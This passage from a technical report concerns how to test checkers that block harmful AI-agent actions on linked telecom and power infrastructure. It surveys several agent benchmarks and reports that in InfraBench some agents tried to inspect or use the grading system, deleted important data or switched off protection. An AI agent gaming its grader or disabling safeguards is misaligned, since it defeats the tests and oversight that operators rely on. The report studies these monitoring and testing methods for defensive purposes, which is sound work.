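The simplest arrangement is an agreement between two companies that already know one of them depends on the other. The telecom company would notify the grid company of any work on the substation's link, and the grid company could object. This would cover the router restart, but it can't reveal conflicts among three or more companies or conflicts caused by a dependency that nobody has recorded.

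An independent body could cover more companies, and similar organisations already do parts of this job. European grid operators coordinate planned outages through regional centres, and in the United States, people who plan to dig must first notify a call centre that alerts the owners of buried cables and pipes. A similar centre for network changes could tell two companies that their plans overlap without showing either one the other's records. It would have to answer far faster than a digging service to be useful to AI agents, so it would suit planned maintenance better than emergency repairs.

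A regulator could require companies to take part, which a voluntary body can't. But telecom and energy usually have different regulators, and one of them would need authority over both kinds of entry. A large cloud provider or network contractor could start sooner because it already handles changes for many customers. However, it would see only its own customers' plans and would have a commercial interest in approving its own work. For most companies, direct notices about a few vital links are the most practical place to start.

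## Testing whether the checker catches cascades

None of the experiments described so far compared how many harmful actions the same checker approved with and without data from other layers. Roy and Hylviu came closest when they removed information about the links between the power and communication networks, which made their predictor's rankings slightly worse. But the predictor could still count the failed components in both networks, so it was not a single-layer check. It also ranked random failures rather than deciding whether an action should run.

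### The experiment

A direct test needs a simulated system with at least two infrastructures, such as a power grid and the telecom network that controls it. The researchers know every dependency, while the checker gets only the records an operator would have. Xia also separated the true grid from the operator's records, but only for one electricity network.

The researchers then write a set of actions, such as restarting routers, switching lines and moving load between servers. They run the simulation twice from each action's starting state, once with the action and once without, using the same random events. Any extra loss of service in the run with the action is harm that the action caused.

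Testing a checker requires defining harm in advance. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which tests agents that repair cloud applications, counts an action as harmful if it makes service more than 10 percent worse for over 30 seconds. Its simulation assumed that harm would spread in the worst possible way, so harmful actions were more common there than in experiments on running software. A checker tested in such a pessimistic simulator can appear to miss harm that would never happen in a real system.

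The same checker judges every action three times. The first time, it has data only from the layer where the action takes place. The second time, it checks each layer separately and blocks the action if any check fails. The third time, it has all the layers' data and the dependencies between them. The second version matters because two companies could run it without sharing a dependency map. In the router example, separate telecom and grid checks would both approve the restart.

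A joint check might catch more harm simply because it blocks more actions. To rule this out, the researchers should compare the versions at the same false-alarm rate. Xia did this by adjusting several gates on half of the cases until they rejected the same share of safe requests, then comparing them on the other half.

The test set also needs harmless actions, preferably ones that closely resemble the harmful ones. For example, the researchers could repeat the router restart with a second control link to the substation. A checker that blocks both versions may just be treating every router restart as dangerous. Some harmful actions, like the flood of routes at Rogers, should be detectable with one layer's data. If the joint check misses more of these than the single-layer check does, the extra data is making the checker worse.

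### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 200 of 10,000 actions (2 percent) are harmful. The table compares a checker that approves everything with one that misses 10 percent of harmful actions and blocks 5 percent of harmless ones.

| | Approves everything | Misses 10%, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions approved | 200 | 20 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0 | 490 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 94.9% |

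The useless checker is more accurate, so a test should report both the miss rate and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of harmless actions that the checker blocks.

The mix of actions in the test also affects what share of the blocked actions are harmful. The second checker blocks 670 actions, of which 180, or 27 percent, are harmful. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, 95 percent of the actions the same checker blocked would be harmful. Researchers who add harmful actions to a test should recalculate this share for the mix that operators would see.

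The miss rate counts all harmful actions equally. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that study power grids, also weights each miss by its severity. If nine harmful actions cause 1 unit of harm each and a tenth causes 91, a checker that misses only the tenth has a miss rate of 10 percent but misses 91 percent of the harm.

Some companies measure how many risky changes their checks catch. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) describes a checker at Amazon Prime Video that looks only at the code being changed. The checker caught an average of 83 percent of risky changes across two datasets. To find out whether a joint check would do better, the company would have to run both checks on the same changes.

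### Where the misses occur

The researchers should also report results by three properties of the cascade, because an overall miss rate alone might not answer the central question.

| Property | Possible groups | Result that would favour a joint check |
|---|---|---|
| Layer crossings before the harm | 0, 1, 2 or more | Similar miss rates at 0, and a lower one for the joint check from 1 upward |
| Delay before the harm | Under a minute, up to an hour, longer | The advantage remains when harm comes late |
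| Distance from collapse | Far, medium, near | The joint check catches actions that become harmful only near collapse |

The router restart has one crossing, from telecoms to power. If the resulting blackout shut down other routers, there would be two crossings. If the joint check's advantage were just as large in cases with no crossings, it would probably come from something other than the links between layers.

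The delay between an action and its harm matters because many checkers predict only a short time ahead. Cai and colleagues simulated one minute, and language models often miss risks several steps away. Researchers testing a checker have to run their own simulation longer than the slowest-draining battery in the system lasts, or they will label some harmful actions as harmless.

The researchers can vary the distance from collapse by repeating the same action in systems that have already lost different numbers of components. They can measure that distance by removing more components at random until the share of components still working drops sharply.

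### How many tests are enough

If a checker misses a share *m* of harmful actions, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, at 95 percent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the checker misses none of 300 harmful actions, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 percent. With 30 actions the bound is 9.5 percent, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 percent. A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

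Small tests can easily make a system look safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a language model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would get through a 313-prompt test without a harmful answer 73 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a checker that occasionally misses a cascade.

Only harmful actions count toward *n* when measuring the miss rate. Dividing actions into three groups for each of the three properties gives 27 combinations, so testing 300 harmful actions in each would require 8,100. If 2 percent of ordinary actions are harmful, researchers would need to draw about 405,000 at random to find that many. Constructing harmful actions deliberately, or reporting each property separately, is more practical.

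The actions also have to be independent. Three hundred restarts of routers that all serve the same substation mostly test one dependency. If the 300 actions involve only 20 different dependencies, and the checker catches either all or none of the actions that involve a given dependency, the test effectively has 20 cases and the bound is 13.9 percent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports this bound after finding no false admissions in 20 components. Dividing the same data into 54 finer units lowers the bound to 5.4 percent, but the paper treats the finer count as descriptive only.

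*Task Success Is Not Enough* addresses this problem by calculating uncertainty from the 47 templates behind its 201 tasks. It found that agents overstepped 11.4 percentage points more often in linked structures than in simple ones, but the 95 percent interval runs from 2.0 to 20.8 points.

Comparing two versions of a checker on the same actions takes fewer cases than measuring each miss rate precisely, because only the actions they disagree on affect the comparison. Suppose the joint check catches 12 harmful actions that the single-layer check misses, and misses 2 that the single-layer check catches. If the two checks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3 percent of the time.

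### What existing tests score

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested how well AI agents repair and set up computer infrastructure. They gave 18 combinations of agent software and language model 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks cover four layers:

- **Hardware**, such as restoring power to a server remotely
- **Local systems**, such as one machine's network settings
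- **Distributed systems**, such as storage spread across several machines
- **User applications**, such as a database

Software then checked the state each agent left behind. The agents passed 91.5 percent of functional checks, which test whether the service works again, and 80.9 percent of durability checks, which test whether the repair survives a restart. They passed only 38.9 percent of cleanup checks, which look for leftovers such as outdated settings. The cleanup figure may not apply to other work, because it comes from just two tasks. In one of them, agents had to clear the marker of an open incident, and they did so in only 1 of 54 checks.

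After the runs, a language model reviewed the agents' command logs for seven kinds of danger and flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Twenty-two were attempts to inspect or use the grading system, which is a good reason to hide the simulator's answers from the agent in any test. The other five deleted important data or switched off protection. Some logs were missing, and Gao and colleagues warn that an unflagged command was not necessarily safe. The review also came too late to block any commands, so it can't show how well a gate would work.

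InfraBench detects some harm outside the component under repair. In one task, its checks caught that some agents had fixed a data service but cut off a neighbouring server. However, all four layers belong to one computing testbed. The testbed doesn't include a power grid or telecom network that depends on its machines, so it can't measure a cascade from one infrastructure to another.

In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) called 128 functions in eight simulated services, including messaging, travel booking and vehicle control, and compared the state before and after each call. Forty-nine functions changed something, and the researchers classified 24 of those as destructive. They then rescored a popular benchmark so that an unrequested destructive call counted as a failure. On the basic tasks, the leading model fell from 77.0 to 62.5 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 71.5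 to 69.0 percent and moved ahead of it.

The same comparison of states would suit a cascade experiment because it can find effects that the documentation omits, but it would have to cover every layer and many starting states. For example, a router with a full battery keeps running after a power cut, so a test that always started with full batteries would miss the router's dependence on the power supply.

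Kovalenko and Redchych's *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (2026) presents EffectWorld, a simulated office and shop in which each tool has a list of what it reads and changes. A program replays the agent's calls to check that the user confirmed every destructive one, that the agent didn't repeat actions such as payments, and that it read the current data before changing it. If the router restart were a tool in EffectWorld, its list might include only the router. A restart the user had confirmed would then pass the program's checks even if it cut off a substation.

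In PowerAgentBench-SS, agents search a standard 39-node grid for the 20 worst of 1,035 possible pairs of failures. They can simulate only 80 pairs, and a hidden evaluator calculates the correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30 percent of the 20 worst pairs and sometimes missed the single worst one. A simple rule that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52 percent and always found the worst pair. A mixture of three screening rules also always found the worst pair but found only 22.5 percent of the 20, so a test should score finding the worst pair separately from finding many of the 20. The benchmark doesn't model voltage limits or communications.

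*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that changed an emulated network shared by many customers damaged other customers' services. The pilot, with 4 to 20 runs per setting, found no damage. The paper attributes this to the agents' tendency to give up when a task went wrong and to the network keeping customers' traffic separate. Such a test can't show how an agent would behave where harm could spread. A cascade experiment should therefore include some actions known to harm another layer, to confirm that the simulator can detect such harm.

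The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI in power systems and industrial control. According to the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), testers can change one part of a set-up, such as its tools or environment, and measure the effect, or make a scenario harder until the model fails. They could use the first method to compare a checker given one layer's data with one given all layers' data, and the second to move a system closer to collapse.

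| Test | What it evaluates | Does it score harm outside the edited system? |
|---|---|---|
| InfraBench | Agents that repair computer systems | Only within the same computing testbed |
| CAREFUL-Bench | Agents' calls to simulated services | Only within the eight services |
| EffectWorld | Agents' calls to tools with declared effects | No |
| PowerAgentBench-SS | Agents that search for dangerous grid failures | No, only overloads and separation within the grid |
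| ANI-Gamut | Agents that configure a shared network | Yes, for other customers of the same network |
| Stormbreaker | AI models and agents in power systems and industrial control | The announcement describes no such score |

### How a test can mislead

**The simulator and the checker may use the same dependency map.** If the map omits the link between the router and the substation, the checker approves the restart, the simulator shows no harm, and the test counts the approval as correct. TwinGridShield's perfect score had this weakness. Roy and Hylviu's test could reveal that their predictor had underrated a measuring device because the simulator included dependencies missing from the predictor's map.

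One remedy is to build the simulator from a complete map and give the checker a damaged copy. The researchers could delete 5, 10 and 20 percent of the dependencies and measure how fast the miss rate rises. They should also add realistic mistakes to the copy, such as the wrong phase labels that caused errors in Xia's ordinary gate.

**The cases may all come from past incidents.** *SENTRY* (2026) and *Learning from Change* (2026) describe tools that predict the risk of a change to a computer system partly from similar past changes. Such a tool may do well on test cases from the same history and still miss a new kind of failure. Company records can also contain wrong labels. *Learning from Change* notes that seemingly successful changes often lead to incidents, so a test that relied on those records could count a missed failure as a correct approval.

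A company can use its incident history to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet recorded. A standard estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If 12 kinds appear only once among 60 incidents, the estimate is 12/60, or 20 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on this kind of probability that stays valid as testing continues. Neither figure applies if the future differs from the past, for example because AI agents make changes that people rarely made.

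**The system may change after the test.** In *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, Biswas and Naeini (2026) trained a predictor of cascade severity on a 118-node grid and applied it to a 300-node one. It was 72 percent accurate without adjustment and 83 percent after limited recalibration. A company's network usually changes less than this at one time, but small changes accumulate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical bounds on an AI agent's risk hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, one of which is that results carry over to new conditions.

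A company should therefore record which versions of the network, the map and the agent it tested, and repeat the test after a major change to any of them. It can also run a new checker silently alongside its existing process for a few months before letting it block actions. Actions the checker flags can still go ahead if the existing process approves them, so the company learns how many of those warnings were false, which it couldn't observe if the actions were blocked.

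### Replaying incidents with a dependency hidden

The researchers can use documented failures to test whether a checker handles mechanisms that really occurred. They would rebuild the relevant part of the system from the official report, propose the original action to the checker and vary the records it receives. The table shows how this could work for the repair in Chile, assuming the simulator reproduces the false trip that the line's owner described.

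| Version | Records given to the checker | Result in the simulator | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Communications data only | Both circuits disconnect | Block or refer to a human |
| 2 | Data from both layers, complete | Both circuits disconnect | Block or refer to a human |
| 3 | Data from both layers, without the link between the module and the relays | Both circuits disconnect | Block or refer to a human |
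| 4 | As in version 2, but engineers have stopped the affected relays from opening the breakers | The line stays connected | Approve |

If the checker fails version 1 and passes version 2, the second layer's data made the difference. Version 3 tests what happens when the decisive dependency is missing. A checker that relies entirely on the map will probably approve the repair, and without other evidence it would be unfair to expect otherwise. The researchers could therefore include an indirect clue, such as a maintenance note that mentions the relays, and see whether the checker refers the action to a human.

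The incident may be in a language model's training data, and the model may recognise it. Changing the names, numbers and layout makes this less likely. Version 4 is a further safeguard, since a model that blocks the repair only because it recognises the blackout will give a false alarm on that version.

The same method would work for the emergency calls at Optus or the server leases at AWS, but few incidents have such detailed reports. A checker that passed ten independent replays could still have a miss rate of up to 26 percent. Researchers would need the larger set of simulated actions to estimate the miss rate. They could use the replays to find mechanisms that their simulator leaves out.
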